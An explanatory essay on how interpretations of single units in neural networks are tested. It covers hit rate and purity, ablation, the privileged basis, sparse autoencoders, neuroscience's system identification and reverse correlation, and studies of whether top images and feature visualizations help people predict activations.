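# Validating interpretations of single units in neural networks

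## What does it mean to interpret a single unit, and what would make the interpretation true?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's numerical weights, adjusting them until the outputs are good enough. The resulting network usually works without anyone knowing how, and interpretability research tries to find out. One of its oldest approaches is to take a single component, look for the inputs that make it respond, and give it a label. Researchers have reported components for curves, dog heads, snow, Python code and the sentiment of a text. Each label is an interpretation, which is a claim about what the component responds to, what it computes, or what it does for the network. These claims need different evidence,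 and much of the trouble in the field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

### How a unit produces its activation

A unit is a component that outputs a single number for a given input, and that number is its activation. The simplest unit is a neuron, loosely named after the nerve cell. It multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually together with a constant, the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

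a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a neuron with no bias, inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is positive, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is zero. A unit is active, or "fires", when its activation exceeds zero or some higher threshold that the researcher picks.

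Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and compute the same kind of sum at every position. The output is a grid of activations, and the filter and its grid together make up a channel. A channel counts as one unit because one set of weights produces the whole grid. But as Feucht and Bau point out, some researchers call the entire channel a neuron and others use the word for one position in the grid, so two papers that report a percentage of "neurons" may be counting different things. There is a similar ambiguity in language models. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each unit has one activation per token, so "this unit fires on French" could refer to French tokens or to whole French passages.

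### Units or directions

A layer of 256 units outputs 256 numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units. There are infinitely many directions, and the units are just the 256 that lie along the axes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for directions too, since a direction, like a single unit, yields one number per input. One can fairly ask why the axes should get special attention.

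The usual reason given for interpreting single units, rather than other directions in activation space, is the nonlinearity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by contrast with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. No nonlinearity acts on them, so someone could multiply them all by a random invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and get a model that computes the same thing with entirely different axes. This doesn't work with ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units receive the sums 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives 1 and −1, so the rotated network computes something else. The paper calls axes that are singled out in this way a privileged basis, and adds that such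 a basis gives features a reason to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Early evidence suggested that single units were no more interpretable than random directions in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) took networks for handwritten digits and for photographs and collected the images that most strongly activated a given unit, then did the same for random directions. The second set of images looked as coherent as the first. The researchers concluded that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them, and that meaning resided in the space as a whole. They based this on looking at the top images.

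Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, tested the same claim quantitatively. Using images labeled for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, they counted how many distinct concepts had a matching unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They then applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 activations and counted again. The number of matched concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation. The rotation discarded no information, though. When the researchers retrained the top of the network, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% on the original activations and to 51.7% on the rotated ones.

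Their comparison may also explain why the earlier study came out differently. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction matched the concept less well than the unit did when scored over the whole dataset. Looking only at the top images would have missed this difference. The test can only find concepts that are in its vocabulary, and random directions are a weak baseline, so a unit that beats them may still do worse than a direction found by searching.

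Researchers search for directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as a main reason for preferring directions to neurons. Another is that researchers can often find directions that encode a single feature. One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The standard search tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers. Nearly all of these numbers are zero for any one input, and the SAE can approximately rebuild the original activations from them.

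Most researchers came to assume that SAE features were a better choice than neurons for interpreting language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested part of that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The researchers scored every neuron for its influence on that choice, kept the most influential ones, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, roughly on a par with SAE features. Much of the earlier gap between neurons and SAE features arose because previous comparisons had used the outputs of a processing block, where no nonlinearity singles out the axes. Using the activations inside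 the block, right after the nonlinearity, cut the number of units needed by a factor of about a hundred, as one would expect from the privileged-basis argument.

This is good evidence that units are a reasonable place to look, but it comes mostly from one grammatical task. A small set of neurons can also produce a behaviour without each neuron having a single meaning. SAEs are limited too because, as Arora and colleagues note, they only approximate the layer, which leaves some of what the network does in an error term that nobody has interpreted.

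### Four claims about a "dog unit"

Suppose the twenty images that most strongly activate a unit in an image classifier all show dogs, and a researcher calls it a dog unit. The researcher could be making at least four different claims.

The mildest claim is that dogs make the unit fire. We can test it with the hit rate, P(active | dog), which is how often the unit fires when a dog is present. If the unit stays silent on most of a varied set of ordinary dog photographs, the claim is false. The twenty strongest images cannot refute it, because the researcher chose them for their high activations. We also have to compare the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, P(active | no dog), which is how often the unit fires without a dog, because a unit that fires on everything has a perfect hit rate. If the two rates are equal, dogs make no difference to the unit. The claim also fails if somebody edits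 the dogs out of the photographs, leaves the lawns, and finds the activations unchanged.

Saying that *only* dogs make it fire is a good deal bolder. Here the number is purity, P(dog | active), the share of the unit's firing that dogs account for. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires on the first three. Under the label "dog" the hit rate is 100%, but purity is only two thirds, because of the cat. Under the label "animal" purity is 100% and the hit rate falls to one half. Only "pet" gets full marks on both. (They call the first quantity "precision" and the second "recall". Papers that treat the unit as the thing making the prediction use the two words the other way round.)

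Purity also depends on how common dogs are in the test images. With hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and a share p of dog images,

purity = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

A unit with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a purity of about 67% if one image in ten shows a dog, but about 15% if one in a hundred does. A purity figure is therefore close to useless without a description of the image collection.

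Read strictly, the claim that a unit responds only to dogs is false if even one picture of something else reliably activates it. In practice, it matters what that picture shows. Wolves and foxes would suggest that the label was too narrow, and a better label might fix the interpretation. Lorries would suggest that the unit is polysemantic. Researchers disagree about where to draw that line. When Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main job, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, according to the IBTimes UK article *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

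The next claim is that the unit computes dog-ness from its inputs. Two units can fire on the same photographs for different reasons. One may combine inputs for snouts, ears and fur in the right arrangement, while the other adds up inputs for leashes and lawns, which happen to accompany dogs in those photographs. A unit may also copy a dog unit in the layer below, in which case the computation happened earlier. To test the claim, the researcher has to examine the incoming weights and the units they come from. The claim fails if those units are unrelated to the features of a dog, or if a model built from the features the unit supposedly combines cannot predict its activation on new images.

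Neuroscientists have long struggled with this gap. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the two fields, write that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often insufficient for understanding how a system computes. A complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* also failed to explain the animal's behaviour. Achterberg and colleagues recommend that each study state its level of analysis, using the three levels of the vision scientist David Marr: the problem the system solves, the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. On their account, finding neurons that encode some property is a result about the parts and does not establish the steps.

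Finally, the label may mean that the network uses the unit to recognise dogs. Even a perfect correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of dogs cannot establish this, because the rest of the network may not use the unit's output. The basic test is ablation, which removes a unit's influence by fixing its activation at zero or at its average. The average is often safer, because zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation. If the network recognises dogs just as well after ablation, it did not depend on that unit, although another unit with the same function may have compensated for the loss. Feucht and Bau describe a case in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered a scene classifier's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

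The claims get harder to establish in this order, but the later ones do not imply all the earlier ones. If a network relied on one unit to recognise both dogs and lorries, it would use the unit to recognise dogs, but the claim that only dogs make the unit fire would be false.

### The demand for falsifiable claims

In practice, researchers often stopped at the twenty pictures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized this practice in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a position paper from Facebook AI Research. They argued that many interpretability methods build intuition from vivid individual examples and leave two assumptions unchecked: that the method reflects something real about the network, and that the examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. A striking picture makes people feel they understand even if neither assumption holds.

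Saliency maps offer a warning from a neighbouring area. A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. When researchers reset all of a network's weights to random values, many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. A plain edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced similar pictures. The maps had looked right because edges look important to people.

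Leavitt and Morcos identify three tempting assumptions about single units: that a picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a separate part of the task, and that its behaviour is typical of the network. Against the first, they cite an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to random noise, like the static of an untuned television. A procedure that searches for the unit's ideal input may return a flat grey square, because grey is the centre of the noise distribution and its most probable point. But almost no sample of noise is near that centre, so somebody who saw only the grey square would badly misunderstand what the unit responds to. Replacing pictures with a measure of selectivity, meaning how much more a unit responds to one class than to others, still leaves the other two assumptions in place.

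They recommend using intuition to generate hypotheses and then testing them. They ask researchers to state in advance what result would count against a claim, show where an example falls in the full distribution, include a baseline, quantify the effect, and run controlled experiments with people whenever a method is supposed to help people understand. The more intuitive a result feels, the more suspicious researchers should be of it.

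They show how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step. They start with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, which nothing could refute because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but nearly empty, since some might turn up by chance. A better prediction is that ablating them lowers test accuracy, because it concerns cause and effect. The strong version is that ablating a curve-selective neuron will hurt accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. This can be tested against the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a curve *direction* should do more damage than removing single neurons.

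This ranking favours claims about what the network uses and somewhat undervalues more modest ones. The claim "This unit fires on at least 80% of dog photographs and on fewer than 1% of the others" involves no ablation, and an afternoon of measurement could refute it. The strong hypothesis also has a weakness that Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge in ablation generally. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows what happens when the network loses a part that was present during training, but not whether it had to develop selective neurons in the first place. To test that, they needed to train new networks with a penalty on selectivity.

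## How do neurophysiologists work out what a cell computes, and does the method carry over?

Neuroscientists can rarely trace all of a cell's inputs, so they present stimuli, record the responses and infer a rule. The most thorough version of this approach is system identification, in which a researcher fits an explicit model of the cell and then tests it on stimuli not used in the fit. For the dog unit, this would mean replacing a label based on twenty pictures with a model that predicts the activation for any picture. The method's weakness is that a model can predict well without showing how the cell arrives at its response.

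### Tuning curves

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that many responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle. Suppose a researcher rotates a bar of light in small steps and, at each angle, counts the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells send. Plotting the count against the angle gives a tuning curve. The bar has to fall within the cell's receptive field, which is the part of the visual field where light affects the response. (Researchers also use the term for the pattern inside that region, meaning where light excites the cell and where it suppresses it.)

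A tuning curve accurately describes one experiment, but people usually want to draw broader conclusions from it. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* points out that going from "this cell responds strongly to bars at this angle" to "this cell encodes whether that angle is present" requires an assumption about all the stimuli the experimenter didn't show. The essay proposes estimating the tuning again from responses to natural images to see whether the curve changes. Its author tried this on the colour tuning of cells in V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaque monkeys.

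A simple artificial unit shows why the curve might change. Let x₁ be the brightness of one pixel and x₂ the brightness of its neighbour, both zero or positive, and let the activation be max(0, x₁ − x₂). If we vary x₁ against a black background, the activation rises in a straight line. If we vary x₂ alone, the activation stays at zero, and we might conclude that x₂ has no effect. But neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be about equally bright, so the activation will often be near zero even where x₁ is high. Real cells behave like this too. *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification* (Wu, David and Gallant, 2006) reports that stimuli that have no effect when presented alone change the responses of many sensory neurons.

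### Fitting a model and testing it

Wu and colleagues treat the whole problem as regression. The researcher has a set of pairs, each consisting of a stimulus x (a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses) and a response y (such as a spike count), and wants the function f that turns any stimulus into the right response, apart from noise:

y = f(x) + noise

Neurophysiologists first choose which stimuli to show, and this choice limits what the rest of the experiment can reveal. In white noise, every pixel varies randomly and independently. This makes the mathematics easy, but the space of possible noise images is huge, and almost none of them contain the structured patterns that excite cells deeper in the visual system. Random sequences of bars or gratings excite early cells well, but they restrict the experiment to features the researcher already had in mind. Natural images excite most cells,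 which is why *Computational Identification of Receptive Fields* (Sharpee, 2013) reviews methods designed for them. However, their pixels are correlated, so a cell that responds to one pixel will also appear to respond to neighbouring pixels unless the analysis corrects for these correlations.

The experimenter then records from a single cell, which is usually possible for only a few hours. The cell's responses vary from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, partly because the animal's attention wanders.

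The researcher then chooses a form for the function f. The simplest is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights w are the receptive field in its second sense. A weighted sum can be negative but a firing rate cannot, so a common improvement is the linear-nonlinear model, f(x) = g(w·x), in which a curve g converts the sum into a firing rate. An artificial neuron with ReLU has exactly this form as a function of its immediate inputs, but only neurons in the first layer have it as a function of the pixels. More flexible models add terms for pairs of pixels or use an artificial neural network as f.

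Flexible models need more data and are more likely to fit the noise, so researchers build in assumptions, for instance that neighbouring weights should be similar. Wu and colleagues show the effect of varying the strength of such an assumption, using a cell in the brain of a zebra finch listening to birdsong. The estimated receptive field was noisy under a weak constraint and too smooth under a strong one. The researchers chose a setting in between because it gave the best predictions.

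Neurophysiologists also judge the finished model by how well it predicts responses to stimuli it was not fitted to. They typically fit it on about 90% of the data and test it on the other 10%. Statistical significance is not enough, because it only means that the receptive field is unlikely to have arisen by chance. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, and its square is the share of the variance that the model explains.

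Even a perfect model of a noisy cell would not explain 100% of the variance in its responses. By presenting the same stimulus repeatedly, researchers can estimate how much of the variance is noise. The remainder, which a perfect model could explain, is the noise ceiling. Suppose a cell's responses have a variance of 10, of which 4 is noise. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the responses explains 36% of the variance, or 3.6, which is 60% of the 6 that any model could explain. When repeated presentations are impractical, the essay on neurophysiology practice suggests training the best black-box predictor available and measuring how close the simple, interpretable model comes to its performance.

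Testing a model on held-out stimuli of the kind it was fitted to can show that it fits the experiment, but showing that it describes the cell requires a different kind of stimulus. Many studies fitted a model to simple artificial stimuli, tested it on new stimuli of the same kind, and got high scores. According to Wu and colleagues, scores were uniformly lower when researchers tested models on natural stimuli. At the time, they thought the field had good first approximations for the primary visual cortex (V1) and one area that processes motion, but nothing comparable for the other visual areas.

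### Two units under white noise

Reverse correlation is a shortcut that uses white noise. The researcher shows the cell thousands of noise images, weights each by the response it produced, and averages them. If the cell responds to a bright spot on the left, the images that excited it will tend to be brighter there, and the average will show the spot. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) presents a technique of this kind that gives a complete model of a cell's light responses, even when the cell has a common kind of nonlinearity.

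We can work out exactly when the shortcut succeeds by applying it to artificial units whose weights we know. Let every pixel value be an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 stands for medium grey, and let the weight vector w have length 1. Write s for the weighted sum w·x. Under these conditions s also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We can split any stimulus into the part that lies along w and a remainder u at right angles to it:

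x = s w + u

The remainder averages zero and is independent of s, so it is also independent of the response r, which depends only on s. The response-weighted average is therefore

E[x r] = w E[s r] + E[u] E[r] = w E[s r]

Take a ReLU unit, r = max(0, s). The product s r equals s² when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of s² is 1, and by symmetry half of it comes from positive values, so E[s r] = ½ and

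E[x r] = w/2

The average image is half the weight vector. With two pixels and w = (0.6, 0.8), it would be (0.3, 0.4), which has the same proportions as w.

A unit that squares the sum, r = s², responds equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative. E[s r] is then the average of s³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The average image is therefore uniform grey, however many trials we run, even though the unit's response depends entirely on w.

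To find w we have to look at pairs of pixels. Instead of averaging x, we average the table xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pixel value with every other, again weighted by the response. Along w the result is E[s² · s²] = E[s⁴] = 3. Along any direction at right angles to w it is 1 × 1 = 1, and the cross terms vanish. In matrix form,

E[xxᵀ r] = I + 2wwᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. For w = (0.6, 0.8) this gives a table with 1.72 and 2.28 on the diagonal and 0.96 in the other two cells. The direction that it stretches most, by a factor of 3, is (0.6, 0.8). We cannot tell w from −w, but neither can the unit.

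A researcher who stopped at the grey average would have wrongly reported that the unit has no receptive field, entirely because of the method. Positive results can also mislead. If we add the two kinds of response, r = max(0, w·x) + (v·x)², with v at right angles to w, the average is still w/2, which looks like a clean result but contains no trace of v. A unit that responds to two unrelated things could therefore pass for a unit that responds to one, because the analysis could detect only one of them.

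Some real neurons behave like squaring units. Many cells in V1, called complex cells, respond to stripes of the right orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. Wu and colleagues show one that fired both for a vertical pattern and for its negative. They fitted a neural network to the cell's responses to natural images, then extracted the patterns that most influenced the network's output. The top two were both vertical stripes, one shifted relative to the other.

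### Testing the predicted best stimulus

Wu and colleagues recommend using a fitted model to generate the stimulus that should excite the cell most, then showing that stimulus to the cell. This is a demanding test because the generated stimulus may be unlike anything in the original data, and a model that relied on correlations in the training images has a good chance of failing.

Three groups published influential experiments of this type in 2019. Walker and colleagues fitted a deep network to neurons in the visual cortex of mice, generated the image it predicted would excite each neuron most, and showed these images to the same mice. Bashivan and colleagues used a deep network to design images that controlled the activity of neurons in V4 of macaques. Ponce and colleagues, who also worked with monkeys, connected an image-generating network to an evolutionary search instead of using a model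 of the cell. The images that made a neuron fire most became the parents of the next generation.

The last approach finds strong stimuli without assuming anything about what the cell computes, so it also makes no prediction that could turn out wrong. Even with a model, the best stimulus only partly describes what the cell computes. A complex cell responds equally well to stripes in different positions, so it has many equally good stimuli, and a single picture cannot show which of its details matter. Feature visualization, the corresponding technique for artificial units, has the same problem.

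In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe in words what kinds of images excite individual neurons. They used digital twins, deep networks trained to predict how individual neurons respond to images, for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and picked the 15 that it predicted would excite the neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that had already described the photographs in detail, condensed the 15 descriptions into a hypothesis. For example, one V4 neuron seemed to prefer a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like shape. An image generator then drew new pictures from the hypothesis alone. The researchers searched over rotations, sizes and positions of these pictures, then used the twin to predict the neuron's response to them.

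For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best of these pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random photographs that went through the same search did so for 8.8%. In V1, the figures were 96.1% and 8.1%. The researchers also wrote descriptions of what *suppresses* a neuron, using the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses. These descriptions worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested but for only 56.6% in V1, against 23.5% for random photographs. The researchers suggest that words may be too coarse for features such as the exact orientation of an edge, though the image generator could also be the cause.

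The gap between 96.1% and 8.8% is hard to explain unless the descriptions contain real information about what the twins respond to. It is less certain that the neurons respond to the same things because, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge, nobody showed the new pictures to a monkey. They also note that the photographs, the language model, the image generator and the V4 twins have overlapping training data, so their outputs may agree for reasons unrelated to the brain. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, so the results cover 84% of the neurons recorded in V1 and 52% of those recorded in V4.

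Such a test also counts only the best picture for each neuron, so a description passes if at least one picture that fits it gets a strong response. Other pictures that fit the description could get little response, and many that don't fit could excite the neuron just as much. The test therefore supports the claim that eye-like shapes can make this neuron fire, but it provides very little evidence that only eye-like shapes do.

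### What changes when the unit is artificial

An artificial unit is easier to study than a biological neuron in several ways. It gives the same activation every time for the same input, unaffected by fatigue or shifts in attention. The researcher can record every other unit at the same time, read all the weights and run as many trials as the computing budget allows. Because the activations contain no noise, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 100%, and any failure to predict an activation is due to the interpretation.

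Full access also changes what counts as success. In neuroscience, a model that predicts a cell's response to any image is a major achievement. For an artificial unit, running the network already gives the exact activation, so researchers instead need a description short enough for a person to understand and use. Neuroscientists with digital twins are now in a similar position. Lad and colleagues started from the observation that a network can predict a neuron's responses accurately and still be as opaque as the neuron.

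The size of the input space remains a problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. For the ReLU unit above, reducing the sampling error in the average image to a tenth of the average's size takes roughly 200 noise images per input number, or about 30 million in total. An experimenter who shows a cell ten images a second for three hours gets through 108,000. Running 30 million images through an artificial network is feasible, but the squaring unit needs a table covering every pair of input numbers, which would have more than 11 billion distinct entries.

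More seriously, many units deep in a network may respond to noise in ways that reveal little. If a unit fires on dogs, no realistic number of random images will contain one. Reverse correlation would find nothing, and as with the squaring unit, this would reflect a limit of the method. First-layer units are much easier to study because each takes input from only a small patch of the image. An 11-by-11-pixel colour patch has 363 values, so about 73,000 noise images would be enough for the same accuracy.

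Borji and Lin applied the approach to artificial networks in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. They fed noise to image classifiers and averaged the noise images that a network assigned to the same class, which gave rough maps that resembled the class. They also used response-weighted averages to recover the filters of convolutional networks. Anyone can read first-layer filters directly from the weights, so recovering them is mainly a check that the method works. The class maps are more informative, but they are first approximations to what a whole network does and would miss anything that cancels out in an average, as the squaring unit does.

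A network trained on photographs has not been trained on noise or synthesised images, so its units may respond to them in ways that play no part in their normal operation. A claim about how a unit behaves on photographs therefore needs evidence from photographs.

Single-unit methods have all these advantages in artificial networks, but the essay on neurophysiology practice argues that tuning curves and synthesised images give people an intuitive sense of how a network works without letting them predict how it will respond to new inputs.

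### Two systems with known answers

Nobody knows the right answer for the brain, so it is hard to tell whether neuroscience's methods find it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's "behaviours" and counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

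They made tuning curves by plotting how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned, with curves that would look familiar to a neurophysiologist. Yet none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting pixel brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of a game.

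In a separate experiment, Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that one game needed and another didn't. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game.

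Some of the study's measurements were correct, although it is often cited as an indictment of neuroscience. Some transistors do switch in step with brightness, and Donkey Kong does fail to start without certain others. The error is to infer a transistor's role from those facts. The tuning experiment was also weaker than a good one in the tradition of Hubel and Wiesel, in which the experimenter controls the stimulus, for example by rotating a bar. Brightness here was an output of the machine and changed along with everything else as the game ran. Jonas and Kording observe that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and they warn against generalising too freely from processors to brains.

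The lesson about sampling applies directly to artificial networks. A label based on one collection of photographs may not hold for other images, just as one based on three games may not hold for other programs, and testing it on a different collection takes little work. The pessimism about individual parts applies less well, because engineers designed the transistors to be interchangeable and to serve any program, whereas training can make a unit specialise, as it seems to have done with the snow unit mentioned earlier.

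Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) examined the prediction step in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well their units predict recordings from monkeys, and regard the top-ranked network as the best model of the brain. When the researchers compared a range of networks this way, very different designs got nearly the same score, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas. The networks may have been equally good models, or the test may have been unable to tell them apart.

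To find out, the researchers replaced the brain with a known network. They used six image networks, including three convolutional ones, a recurrent one (which feeds signals back to earlier stages) and a transformer (which uses attention to combine information from all over the image). Each network served in turn as the target, and all six designs were candidates. The candidate that matched the target's design was normally a copy trained from a different random starting point. The researchers took 3,000 units from each target layer and showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They then used linear regression to predict each target unit's responses from the units of each candidate, and tested the predictions on held-out images. The responses contained no noise.

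The right design was the best match in most layers, but a wrong one matched better in several layers of three of the targets. The most awkward case was ResNet18, a convolutional network without feedback. The recurrent network best matched some of its layers, so a neuroscientist with the same data would have inferred feedback connections that didn't exist. A different measure, which compares the pattern of similarities between images in two layers, ranked the right design first for every target, though sometimes by a small margin.

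The choice of images also affected the outcome. Textures and noise were worse at separating right from wrong candidates than photographs or synthetic objects, even in early layers, where one might expect them to be ideal. This may be partly because that set had only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more.

The researchers then set a more realistic task, since a neuroscientist's candidates will never include an exact match. A neuroscientist is more likely to ask whether the brain does something like convolution or something like attention. The researchers compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as candidates for three targets, excluding candidates that shared the target's design. The scores of the two families overlapped in almost all layers. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, predicted monkey neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, or slightly better.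 A high score therefore cannot show that two systems work in the same way.

These experiments tested broad claims about architecture, and the regression had thousands of adjustable weights for each target unit, which made it easy for wrong candidates to perform like the right one. A label such as "dog" has no weights to adjust, so it is stronger evidence when the label predicts a unit's activation across varied images. But this evidence concerns only what the unit responds to. On ordinary photographs, the label could predict the activation of the leash-and-lawn unit described earlier as well as that of a unit that detects the dog itself.

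Han and colleagues suggest looking for stimuli to which rival models respond differently, instead of measuring overall fit. A network with only local connections and one with dense connections might respond alike to most photographs. They should differ when two distant parts of an image change together, because only the densely connected network can combine those parts early on. For the dog unit, the equivalent stimuli would be a picture of a dog on a sofa and a picture of a lawn with an abandoned leash. A few dozen such pictures could distinguish between the two explanations, even though thousands of ordinary dog photographs would not.

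## Do the strongest examples and synthesised images show what a unit responds to?

Most labels for units in image networks are based initially on images that activate the unit strongly. To find them, a researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the top nine or twenty. For a convolutional channel, researchers usually sort by the average over its grid of activations. The alternative is feature visualization, which synthesises an image that activates the unit strongly.

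### Synthesising an image

Feature visualization relies on the fact that one can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the activation. The procedure typically starts from random noise, changes every pixel a little in the direction that helps, and repeats this many times. The simplest version looks for the image x with the highest activation a(x). In practice this tends to produce noisy patterns that excite the unit and mean nothing to people, so researchers add regularisation, which steers the search towards images that people can read. A general form of the objective is

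x* = argmax over x of { average over t of a(t(x)) − λR(x) }

Here t is a small random change to the image, such as a shift or a rotation, so the image has to activate the unit even when the image moves a little. R(x) is a penalty on an unwanted property, such as high-frequency noise, and λ sets its strength. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several kinds of regularisation because earlier images were harder to recognise. Most of the experiments below use the version that Chris Olah and colleagues published in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

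Regularisation makes a synthesised image depend partly on what researchers think a good image looks like. Photographs avoid this problem, but the things in them often appear together. Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so the top photographs may not show whether the eyes or the face activates the unit. Advocates of feature visualization hoped that a synthesised image would contain only what drives the unit.

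### What the extremes leave out

Researchers use both sorting and synthesis to look for the images that produce a unit's strongest responses. ImageNet, the dataset used in most of this research, has more than a million photographs, so the top nine are less than 0.001% of it.

Suppose a unit fires on 50,000 photographs out of a million. Of these, 5,000 show dogs and activate it strongly, while the other 45,000 show lorries and activate it about half as much. The top nine photographs will all show dogs, and a synthesised image will probably look like a dog too, yet the purity of the label "dog" is only 10%.

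A random sample of the photographs that make the unit fire would reveal the lorries. Dividing the range of activations into bands and drawing the same number of photographs from each is better still, because it shows where the label stops working. Here, "dog" would be a good label for high activations but not for moderate ones. A sample from the bottom band could also reveal dogs that the unit missed. To estimate overall purity from such a sample, each band must be weighted by the total number of photographs in it.

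### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If these pictures explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to an image they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. These were either synthesised or photographs from the dataset. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel.

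The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. The ordering was the same in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as readers of publications often do, accuracy was only 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

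The test images were photographs, which arguably gave photographs an unfair advantage over synthesised images. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right. A bigger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they took the test photographs from the two extremes of the response range to make the task as easy as possible.

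The same laboratory then tested whether synthesised images help people separate the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them, which is supposed to be these images' special strength. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy they covered the square patch that reduced the activation most, and in the other the patch that reduced it least. Participants then chose the copy they thought activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

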